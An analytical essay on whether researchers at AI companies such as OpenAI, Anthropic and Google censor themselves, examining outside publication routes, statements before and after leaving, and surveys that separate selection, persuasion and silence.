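Many company researchers write on their own websites or on LessWrong, often with a note that the views are their own. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, began his 2025 essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* with such a note. A manager can still object to an essay that carries one.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes a newsletter that is older than the company. In May 2026, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. Clark said he had reached this view reluctantly, from publicly available information. A month later he and a colleague published an article on the same subject for Anthropic, so the company was evidently not stopping him from writing about it.

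Researchers can also use LessWrong to publish arguments they have already made inside their company. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger posted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* there, a public version of a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. He does not seem to have been using the forum to bypass his colleagues.

A blog post can appear the day its author finishes it, and anyone can read it. But no referee checks it first, and a university hiring committee will probably give it less weight than a paper. Any other drawbacks depend on the subject. Readers can check a forecast like Clark's against the public information he used. The researcher with the failed safety test may breach her confidentiality agreement if she includes her results, but without them readers have to take her word for the failure.

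### Papers with outside coauthors

A company researcher can gain credibility by writing with people who don't work for her employer. The most prominent recent example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, in which Chan, Winter and colleagues warned that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Four of the 22 authors listed a company post: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Clark and the economist Anton Korinek of Anthropic. Dawn Song listed only the University of California, Berkeley, but *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that she is also Meta's vice-president of AI research. Stan adds that the authors wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a programme at the University of Cambridge.

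The paper counts as critical research because its proposals could constrain the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period and having outside auditors work within the companies. But nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic would have blocked it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and had published his own essay on automated research that month. Both companies had said publicly that the world might need to slow AI development.

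Publishing through Cambridge let senior people from competing companies make a joint statement, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily have hosted. It also put their names beside those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most famous scientists, which helped attract the press. Olson (2026) calls the publication a white paper, a report that authors usually release without a journal's peer review, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

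The company authors do not seem to have contributed any unpublished data. Chan and colleagues took their figures on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from public reports. Relying on public data limited what they could conclude. Their argument depends on *r*, a measure of whether growth in research effort outpaces the rising difficulty of new discoveries. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. The best available estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the plausible ranges for two of them extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

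Those estimates measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers, which is a poor guide to companies that keep much of their work secret. Chan and colleagues write that better estimates would require data on how companies divide their research spending. Pachocki and Clark could presumably find out what their own companies spend, but they put their names to a paper that asks governments to consider making companies report it. Their employers may have refused to release the figures, or the two may never have asked. Even a company with no objection to the paper could withhold the figures because rivals would find them useful.

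Outside coauthors can also say things that their company colleagues might not. The day after the paper came out, its lead author, Alan Chan, told reporters in Washington, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Chan and another coauthor, Sam Manning, who both work at the think tank GovAI, spent most of the briefing on what they said was already going wrong at the companies. The paper uses milder language, calling the companies' voluntary reporting "incomplete and uneven". The company authors may have resisted stronger wording, or the group may have left out current failures because it was writing about a future danger. Dated drafts would help show which explanation is right.

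Working with outsiders is riskier when researchers need to share unpublished results. Mowshowitz quotes a description of Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni as lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning. The paper had authors from several companies and nonprofits, and neither Korbak nor Balesni worked for a frontier developer at the time. They later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in 2026, partly for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety group. Nobody has attributed their dismissal to the paper, but a colleague who wants to write with outsiders now has to work out which conversations OpenAI would permit.

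### Pseudonyms and removed names

The "Stochastic Parrots" paper is much better evidence that authors could not publish through their employer, because Google had ordered them to retract it. When it appeared in March 2021, the last of its four listed authors was "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a joke that hardly anyone in the field could miss. The pseudonym kept the real name of Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead, off a paper that Google had refused to support, while showing colleagues that she stood by it. According to the paper's acknowledgements, an employer had required some of the people who worked on it to remove their names.

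Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, shortly before the conference. It said she had moved confidential files out of the company, and it did not give the pseudonym as a reason.

The paper still went through peer review at a conference, but the people who removed their names gave up credit for it. A junior researcher who had spent three months on the paper could not list it when she applied for her next job, although other researchers went on to cite it thousands of times. When a name is removed, readers also can't tell that another Google employee agreed with the criticism, or consider whether a hidden author had a grudge.

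A pseudonym meant to conceal its owner would have to be less playful, and it might still fail. If only four people at a company study a subject, they will be the obvious suspects when a pseudonymous paper on it draws on inside knowledge.

### Anonymous accounts to journalists

When an employee talks to a reporter, the reporter decides which facts matter and will probably leave out most of the technical detail. But the employee may reach millions of readers without giving her name. A good reporter also looks for a second source and asks the company to respond. These checks partly make up for the lack of peer review, though a reporter usually can't rerun an experiment.

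Two of the anonymous cases that AIWI collected show how much documents matter. In April 2025 insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Readers could not tell from these accounts whether the tests had become worse or only faster. In August 2025 Reuters published the contents of an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. AIWI reports that 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies and that the Senate began an investigation.

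Meta would not have approved a paper that reproduced its confidential rules, but few employers would, so its refusal would reveal little about how it treats ordinary research. AIWI claims that in these two cases and three others, the company's internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. Without the companies' accounts, AIWI can't show that each source had tried those channels or had good reason not to.

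### Publication after leaving

Some researchers publish as soon as they resign. Zoë Hitzig announced her departure from OpenAI in February 2026 in a New York Times essay that criticised the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. David Robinson, who was responsible for the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's products, resigned that autumn and described the company's culture as broken in The Atlantic, according to Dnews' *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας της OpenAI*. Former employees can write essays like these mainly from experience and judgement, but a quantitative study is harder to write after leaving because they lose access to the company's data.

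Tom Cunningham's work after OpenAI shows what this can mean in practice. His earlier research on how people use ChatGPT concerned a subject on which OpenAI holds records that outsiders can't get. At METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, he led a study of whether AI progress could start to feed itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that progress would accelerate without any extra staff or computing power if

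(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (AI gain from better algorithms) > 1

They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent. They infer that progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the gain seems to be growing.

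The return to research depends partly on the share of companies' research spending that goes to running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues write "No data available" for this share in their table of evidence, and they assume it is low. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If such work makes up 10 per cent of research spending and grew 100-fold over a year, while staff and computing power for experiments tripled, research effort would have grown at a rate of 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln 100, or 1.45, not the 1.10 they assume. If algorithms improved no faster than they assume, the return to research would then be 0.76, and the threshold would rise from 15 to 20 per cent. An economist at OpenAI might be able to look up the real share, but the company would probably treat it as a trade secret.

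There is no public evidence that Cunningham proposed this study at OpenAI or that the company would have stopped it. He had complained of pressure on his team before he left, so he might have expected trouble. But OpenAI published its own account of how AI speeds up its research in September 2026, the same month as the latest version of his paper, and the finding that progress is not yet self-reinforcing would not obviously embarrass the company. His resignation is therefore better evidence of constraint than his paper.

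Leaving the company also seems to have limited this study's data less than one might expect. Chan and colleagues, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, also used public figures, asked for the same information about spending, and cited Cunningham's paper. An author inside a company may know more than a former employee but be no freer to publish it. Even so, Hashim suggests in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that access may tempt outside experts to join AI companies even more than the pay does.

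Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, and a version of the paper was available by July 2026. The research would have taken some of those ten months wherever he worked. Leaving gave him some independence, since METR helped fund the study and none of his eight coauthors listed a post at an AI company. But METR relies on AI companies for early access to some models, so he is not completely free of their influence.

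### Whether the routes show freedom or constraint

These examples could be evidence that companies constrain their researchers only weakly, because the work still becomes public. They could also be evidence of a real constraint, since people would arguably not give up data, credit or a job without one.

The first reading overlooks work that never appeared anywhere. To test it, an investigator could ask researchers in confidence about every critical study they had started in the past three years. If 45 out of 50 studies had been published somewhere with their main results intact, the constraint would look weak. If only 15 had, and most of those lacked the data needed to make them convincing, outside routes would be a poor substitute for publishing through the company.

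The second reading assumes that authors would rather have published inside the company. In the decision model, suppose a full company paper is worth 10 to a researcher, getting approval subtracts 2, and a blog post without internal data is worth 6. If she chooses the blog post, she must expect review to subtract at least another 2, perhaps through deleted findings or an angry manager. But if she also values quick publication at 3, the blog post is worth 9, and she will choose it even if she expects no trouble from review.

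Comparing critical and favourable work by the same researchers would help to show whether they publish outside the company to avoid review or because they like the speed or the audience. If they publish 30 per cent of both their favourable and their critical experiments outside, they probably like the speed or the audience. If the figure for critical experiments is instead 70 per cent, they are probably avoiding review. The comparison should leave out opinion pieces, which suit a blog whatever their message.

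A change in company policy would be a clearer test. Suppose a company promises to answer every submission within two weeks and to remove only trade secrets, private data and dangerous instructions. If staff believe the promise and critical papers start to appear under the company's name, fear of review had been leading researchers to publish elsewhere. If researchers keep posting on LessWrong instead, they probably already preferred to publish there.

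Researchers' freedom to publish criticism may depend on their rank. Pachocki and Clark could sign a paper that called for outside control of their own companies, but they are among the most powerful people in the industry. If junior colleagues with the same views appear mostly as anonymous sources or unnamed contributors, they are constrained even if their bosses can publish freely.

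## What researchers say before and after they leave

If an employer's power keeps a researcher quiet, her public statements should change once she has left. An investigator can check this by choosing one question, such as whether the company tests its models carefully enough, and comparing what she said about it before and after she left. She may use harsher words, take up a subject she used to avoid, or give a different answer.

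A change in what a researcher says after leaving a company is weak evidence of self-censorship, because she may have changed her mind. Suppose a researcher says nothing about her company's tests for years, resigns in June and says in July that they are poor. If she wrote to a colleague two years earlier that the tests were poor, she is voicing an old belief. If she first saw bad results in May, the belief is new and may be why she resigned. Her public statements are the same in both cases, so an investigator needs a dated record from her time at the company, such as an email or memo.

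### Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage has one of the fullest public records of what a researcher said before and after leaving an AI company. He worked at OpenAI for more than six years, until October 2024, and led its policy research. His last role was advising on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

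Brundage's view on how cautiously to release models seems to have stayed the same. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared misuse. Brundage co-wrote *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which explained that the gaps between stages left time to study risks and benefits. In March 2025 OpenAI published a post suggesting that this caution had been excessive. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage praised most of the post but called the attitude behind its account of GPT-2 "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

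Brundage's tone was new, but OpenAI's position had changed more than his. In 2019, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, was likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Brundage was therefore agreeing with his employer when he defended staged release that year, but by 2025 the same defence meant criticising a company he had left. He wrote that if he were still at OpenAI he would be asking why the post took this position. He may have meant that he would ask colleagues, in which case the public would never have heard about it.

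His view on outside audits changed even less. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper on which he was lead author while at OpenAI, recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits of AI systems. OpenAI had evidently let him argue for something that could constrain it. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote third-party audits. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

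Two days before he left OpenAI, Brundage complained about limits on publishing. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that so many people reviewed the company's output that it was hard for him to publish on all the topics important to him. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write several versions of the company's policies, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

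Others described this more strongly. Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say in published research. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who covers AI and capitalism, concluded that the company was policing Brundage's publications too harshly. Brundage named no paper that OpenAI had blocked. He wrote that he had already published on all the subjects he planned to study next, but that his angle and how quickly he shared his findings would change. Comparing only the topics he published on before and after leaving would therefore miss the changes he expected.

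Brundage also gave reasons for leaving that were unrelated to fear. He wanted to be less biased, and he said policymakers often dismissed warnings about rapid progress as hype when they came from industry. In the decision model, a researcher whose warnings are taken more seriously once she is independent has a higher *V*, the value of speaking, so she may speak more even if her employer never threatened her.

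Sam Altman and Jason Kwon were among those who commented on drafts of Brundage's post. He nevertheless wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, though he added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He had already told executives and the board where he thought the company fell short, and he kept those criticisms private, as most advisers to a board would.

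In a farewell message to colleagues, reproduced in The Obsolete Newsletter, he urged them to speak up. "I think people almost always assume that it's harder/more costly" than it is, he wrote. If he was right, OpenAI's staff overestimated *p*, the chance of a penalty. But his own job was to raise concerns, so he may have underestimated the risk to others.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, changed his mind about the danger before he left Google. In 2015, two years after he joined, he told The New Yorker that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He announced his resignation on 1 May. He later put the chance that AI would end humanity within thirty years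 at 10 to 20 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That estimate is more specific than his March 2023 statement but consistent with it.

Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and that he couldn't do so while Google paid him. He objected when the New York Times implied that he had left in order to criticise Google, and wrote on Twitter that the company "has acted very responsibly".

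In a 2025 podcast interview, Hinton said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but that at a big company "you kind of censor yourself" because damaging the company feels wrong even if you could get away with it. If he would have held back without any threat of a penalty, his restraint was closer to loyalty than to censorship, like that of the Anthropic researcher who decides not to write about a rushed test.

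He did criticise Google in April 2025, when he told CBS he was disappointed that it had reversed its stance on military uses of AI. But Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, almost two years after he left, so he could not have been holding this criticism back as an employee.

### Adler, Hitzig, Campbell and Irving

Other well-known leavers have less on record from their time as employees. Steven Adler led safety work on OpenAI's products and on longer-term risks, and left in late 2024 after four years. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the posts Adler published in January 2025. "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside," he wrote, adding that no company knew how to keep such systems working towards human goals. While at OpenAI he had co-written papers on governing AI agents and on how people could prove online that they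 were human, but he does not seem to have spoken publicly about the race. He may have kept his fears to himself, or they may have grown in his last months there.

He wrote about the whole industry and said he would miss many parts of his time at OpenAI. He posted on the day American technology shares fell on news of a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many people were talking about an AI race that day, including some who had never worked for an AI company.

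The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she accused the company of repeating Facebook's mistakes, though SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she did not think advertising was bad in itself. Five months earlier, she had co-written OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, which took no position on advertising.

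Hitzig had little reason to take a public stand against advertising earlier, because Altman, her chief executive, had called it a "last resort" in 2024. She wrote that she "once believed" she could help AI developers get ahead of the problems they would create, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of “Facebook” path* (2026). She describes changing her mind during her two years at OpenAI, but her own recollection is the only evidence of when. She also held a fellowship at Harvard, so she had less to lose than someone who needed another job in the industry.

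Rosie Campbell, who worked on Brundage's team, made much the same complaint before and after she left. In her farewell message on OpenAI's Slack in late 2024, she thanked the company for supporting unusual policy research but said that some of the past year's changes had "unsettled" her and that she could no longer see a place there for her work. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had been "very research-focused" when she joined and became "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*.

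Her testimony was more specific than her farewell message to colleagues. She described how Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board evaluated it, and Piedmont Exedra reports that she worried that the directors appointed after Altman's return in 2023 had less safety experience than their predecessors. But Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness and asked for such details, and people have ordinary reasons to leave them out of a farewell.

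Geoffrey Irving, who gave Palisade his 50 per cent estimate of extinction risk, is now chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. He gave the same figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). At OpenAI he was already working on how to control AI that knows more than its overseers. He was lead author of *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), which proposed training AI systems to argue against each other so that people could judge answers too difficult to check directly. He does not appear to have published an estimate of extinction risk while at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so outsiders cannot tell whether he already held this one when he worked there.

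### Beliefs that former staff say they already held

Some departing researchers have said when they formed their views. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of superhuman AI, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", according to Nolan. By his account, he was voicing a long-held view in public for the first time. He had evidently argued with the leaders directly, so he may have kept the dispute private because he still hoped to persuade them.

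Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years, told the New York Times that researchers had originally thought they could train a research project on almost any data. He came to believe that OpenAI's use of copyrighted material was illegal once it was selling products, and said this was one reason he left. OpenAI replied that fair use protected its methods. If Balaji remembered the sequence correctly, he was not censoring himself in his early years, because he did not yet think the practice was illegal.

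People may also stay quiet about an old disagreement long after they leave. Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-leader, reportedly helped drive the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and had not publicly criticised its approach to safety by the following January. In a 2025 deposition, he confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Someone who had read only his public statements would have found no change after he left and might have concluded that he had no complaint.

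Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, thanked Altman publicly when she left in 2024. In testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, she described a concern about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. She was an executive and now runs a rival company, but her case suggests how much criticism a courteous farewell can omit. Courts can compel testimony from people who would never have volunteered an opinion, although lawyers still choose the witnesses.

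### Other reasons statements change

AI systems and the companies that build them change between the statements a researcher makes before and after leaving. Jeffrey Wu, an author of the GPT-2 papers, left OpenAI in July 2024. That September, responding to reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company, he told Vox that its original nonprofit had been "disempowered". Brundage had said in 2019 that he was initially concerned when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, but that the details and his colleagues' similar worries had reassured him. If he is less reassured today, the reason could be the company's later restructuring rather than earlier self-censorship.

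Researchers who leave also differ from those who stay. A researcher is most likely to resign when she is most discontented, so she may be at her angriest when she makes her first statement afterwards. Those who leave for a better salary or a shorter commute seldom publish their reasons.

A new position may reward criticism. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, from backers including an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in audits. Kahn reports that current and former staff of frontier developers had also given money, and Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried". If he decided that audits were unnecessary, AVERI would lose its purpose. But OpenAI had also offered him funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones after he left. It promised not to review his publications as a condition of this support, and in October 2024 he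 had not decided whether to accept. If he had come to rely on the support, he would have had a reason to soften any criticism of OpenAI.

Contracts can keep people quiet after they leave. Brundage, Adler and Campbell all left OpenAI after it had released former staff from most of its non-disparagement agreements, while some people at Google DeepMind had signed clauses that forbade criticism for life. Because OpenAI's former staff were freer to talk, comparing the two groups could make OpenAI look like the company with more to hide.

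Memory is also unreliable. The political scientist Gregory Markus compared the opinions Americans gave in 1973 with how the same people remembered those opinions in 1982. They tended to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they really were. A researcher who fears AI today may likewise wrongly remember fearing it three years ago, which would make a new belief look like an old one she had suppressed.

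According to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the team Leike had led, but OpenAI had already disbanded it in May. The mistake could be Campbell's or the reporter's, and the court transcript would show which.

### Comparing leavers with stayers

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of what AI company researchers say before and after they leave. Hinton and Brundage felt constrained, and before leaving they had already said, in milder terms, much of what they said afterward. But they are known because they spoke, so their cases can't show how often leaving changes what a researcher says.

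A study could do better by comparing leavers with colleagues who stayed, over the same months. Suppose readers who don't know who has left score each person's public statements from 0 to 10 for how critical they are of the company. Leavers rise from 2 to 6 over two years, while stayers rise from 2 to 5. The estimated effect of leaving is

(6 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 1

Three of the four points would then reflect something that affected everyone, such as alarming progress in AI. The calculation assumes that the leavers would have changed as much as the stayers did if they had stayed. If they left because they had become more worried than their colleagues, the remaining point could reflect that worry rather than their new freedom to speak.

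Statements by researchers who stay at AI companies have certainly changed. In September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned, OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 70 per cent if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Irving's estimate of 50 per cent falls between that and the more than 10 per cent Evan Hubinger gave while at Anthropic, but the three estimates are for different conditions and timescales.

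Individual posts are a better measure of the views of researchers who stay than open letters are. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised the July 2026 pacing letter for not spelling out the full scope of the threat, because this allowed people with different fears to sign. Scoring the letter's wording would therefore underestimate how worried some signers were.

The Obsolete Newsletter's author looked up four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that, of 29 authors who were then at OpenAI, only five still worked there in October 2024. The count may include some people twice. Although the list was not made for this purpose, it could be the start of a sample for comparing what researchers say before and after they leave, because everyone on it put their name to public AI research while employed at OpenAI.

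However, five stayers are too few to detect an effect of 1 point. If individual changes in score typically vary by about 3 points, a comparison of 24 leavers with five stayers would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 70 people in each group, which would mean including several companies.

The sample should also include people who went to different kinds of employer. If fear of the old employer had kept researchers quiet, they should criticise it more after leaving, wherever they go. If donors reward criticism, the increase should be concentrated among those who join nonprofits with such donors. People who move to a rival are useful because an investigator can score what they say about both companies. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved to Anthropic in 2024. If people who make that move become harsher about OpenAI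 and gentler about Anthropic, they may be deferring to their new employer, or they may have moved because they already thought Anthropic was better. The investigator would therefore need their opinions of both companies from before the move. Those who go into government, as Irving did, may face official limits on what they can say, so their silence would not mean that they were content.

A confidential yearly survey, which could help separate loyalty from fear as reasons for silence, would also help to show whether researchers who speak out after leaving hold new beliefs or old ones. Researchers could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and each answer would stay sealed until the researcher agreed to release it. If a researcher answered 30 per cent three years running but said nothing in public until she resigned and published that figure, her answers would show that she had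 held the belief throughout. Answers that rose from 5 to 10 to 30 per cent before she resigned would show that the belief was new.

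## Selection, persuasion or silence: explaining agreement inside AI companies

Outsiders have to judge what most researchers at AI companies think from what they say, or don't say, while still employed. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers in the wider field think that AI companies release models before testing them properly, but only 15 per cent of one company's researchers say so publicly. The rest defend the company's approach or say nothing against it. Critics there could be afraid to speak, but the gap could also arise if everyone said what they thought.

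One possibility is self-selection, in which people who already share a company's outlook join it and stay. The best argument for this explanation is that it doesn't require anyone to threaten researchers or change their minds. A researcher who thinks it is too early to build more powerful models will probably not apply to a company that builds them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers anonymously about AI systems that could take over AI research. Participants at frontier developers said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join these companies.

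Another possibility is persuasion, in which staff sincerely change their minds after joining. They may do so because they use models before release, see unpublished test results, and watch managers decide whether to delay a launch. One former frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remembered the arguments sceptics had made two and four years earlier, and that "they just turned out to be false". If evidence unavailable to outsiders has persuaded staff, outsiders should take their agreement seriously. But staff could change their minds just as sincerely because they hear one side of the argument from colleagues every day.

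The third possibility is silence, in which critics keep their views but censor themselves. The best argument for this explanation is that some staff have described or shown self-censorship. All four signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names. At Anthropic, staff had shared fears in a group chat before Jacob Coxon published his.

### How the same public figure can arise

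Take a pool of candidates in which 30 per cent hold the critical view. If critics join the company at 0.41 times the rate of everyone else, their share of the staff is

(0.3 × 0.41) / (0.3 × 0.41 + 0.7) = 0.15

If critics join at the same rate as everyone else but half are later persuaded, 15 per cent of staff remain critics. If critics join at the same rate and keep their views but half stay silent, 15 per cent of staff criticise publicly. An outsider who counts public statements gets 15 per cent in all three cases.

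An investigator could tell the cases apart by also finding out what staff say anonymously, what they thought before they joined, and what they say after leaving. The table gives the percentage of critics she would find.

| Measure | Selection | Persuasion | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Anonymous answers | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Views before joining | 15 | 30 | 30 |
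| Statements after leaving | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Anonymous answers can show whether staff agree or are keeping quiet about disagreement. If they do agree, their views before joining can show whether they already agreed or were persuaded later. What people say after leaving is a second check on silence, which is useful if staff don't trust a promise of anonymity.

At a real company, all three processes probably operate at once. Suppose critics make up 30 per cent of the hiring pool and 24 per cent of those who join. Later, 20 per cent of those recruits criticise the company anonymously and 15 per cent do so publicly. Of the 15-point gap between the hiring pool and public criticism, selection accounts for 6 points, persuasion for 4 and silence for 5. The 4 points are a net change, which could mean that among 100 recruits, eight critics came round to the company's view and four supporters became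 critics.

### Where the table fails

The last row is the least reliable. A researcher whose colleagues persuaded her may change her mind again after a year among university friends. If every persuaded critic did this, the figure after leaving would rise to 30 per cent, just as it would if they had never been persuaded and had only kept quiet. Contracts can cause the opposite error. If a non-disparagement clause still binds people who have left, silenced critics may stay silent, which would keep the figure at 15 per cent.

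Selection can also look like persuasion when critics join and then leave. Suppose a company hires 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are critics. Over three years 177 of the critics resign, nobody else leaves, and nobody changes their mind. The company is left with 123 critics among 823 researchers, or 15 per cent. An investigator who surveyed all the new hires and later surveyed the remaining staff would see the share of critics fall from 30 to 15 per cent, and might conclude that the company had persuaded half its critics. To avoid this mistake, she would need to compare the remaining researchers' answers with the ones they gave when they were hired.

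Anonymous answers can mislead too, if critics are more or less willing than others to take part.

### What surveys of researchers have found

No published survey appears to include all four figures for the staff of any frontier developer. Most existing surveys compare industry researchers with university researchers and report the answers without names, so they come closest to the anonymous row of the table.

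An early survey found little difference between industry and academic researchers in how much they trusted AI companies. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at leading machine-learning conferences in autumn 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Industry researchers trusted Google and OpenAI slightly less than academics did, but chance could explain either gap. They gave Google an average of 1.25 (37 answers), compared with 1.40 from academics (97 answers), and OpenAI 1.21 (19 answers), compared with 1.55 (92 answers). After allowing for gender and for where people had studied and worked, the study found no significant link between workplace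 and trust.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the survey took place three years before ChatGPT. The "industry" group also combined researchers from different companies, including Amazon researchers rating Google, so the averages don't show what Google's own staff thought of Google.

The same survey suggests how much opposition might go unheard. Zhang and colleagues asked people who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Most said they would raise it with a superior, but only about a third expected to speak out in the media or online. If they behaved as they predicted, an outsider who relied on public statements would miss about two-thirds of the opponents. Some of those would not be censoring themselves, since they may think a private complaint works better. In addition, most respondents were academics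 imagining a situation they had never faced.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 5 per cent in both industry and academia. Industry researchers were a little more hopeful, giving a median 12.75 per cent chance of an "extremely good" outcome from human-level AI, compared with 10 per cent among academics.

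However, extinction risk is a poor topic for detecting disagreement with an employer. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher at one of these companies who fears extinction may therefore be agreeing with her boss, while a colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary may keep quiet. Questions about the companies' conduct would be a better way to detect disagreement.

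Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 60 per cent of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, drawing them from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. Even if each group had only 100 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so the 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

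Staff had less reason to hide their views from Pew than from their managers, so silence alone probably does not explain the gap. Selection and persuasion are both possible explanations, because the survey did not establish what the company experts thought before they took their jobs. The two groups may also differ in other ways. Among all the experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to be good for the country, so the gap could be partly due to companies employing a higher proportion of men, if they did.

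The 39 per cent who expressed doubt are also a large share. If far fewer of these experts criticise AI companies publicly, silence could be common even though it does not explain the difference between companies and universities. But Pew's respondents worked at all kinds of private companies and were asked about American companies in general, not their own employers.

### Differences by role

Comparing industry with academia also hides differences between jobs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those he emailed, and reported safety researchers' answers separately. Participants rated their agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 for industry staff, 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers.

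The sample included only 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, and judging by the averages, probably only 14 and 7 of them answered these questions. With 14 industry answers, the margin of error on the gap between industry and academia is about 0.7 points, more than twice the gap. Field also found that 36 per cent of industry staff wanted to build highly capable AI as fast as possible, compared with 23 per cent of academics, a difference of about two people in a group of 14.

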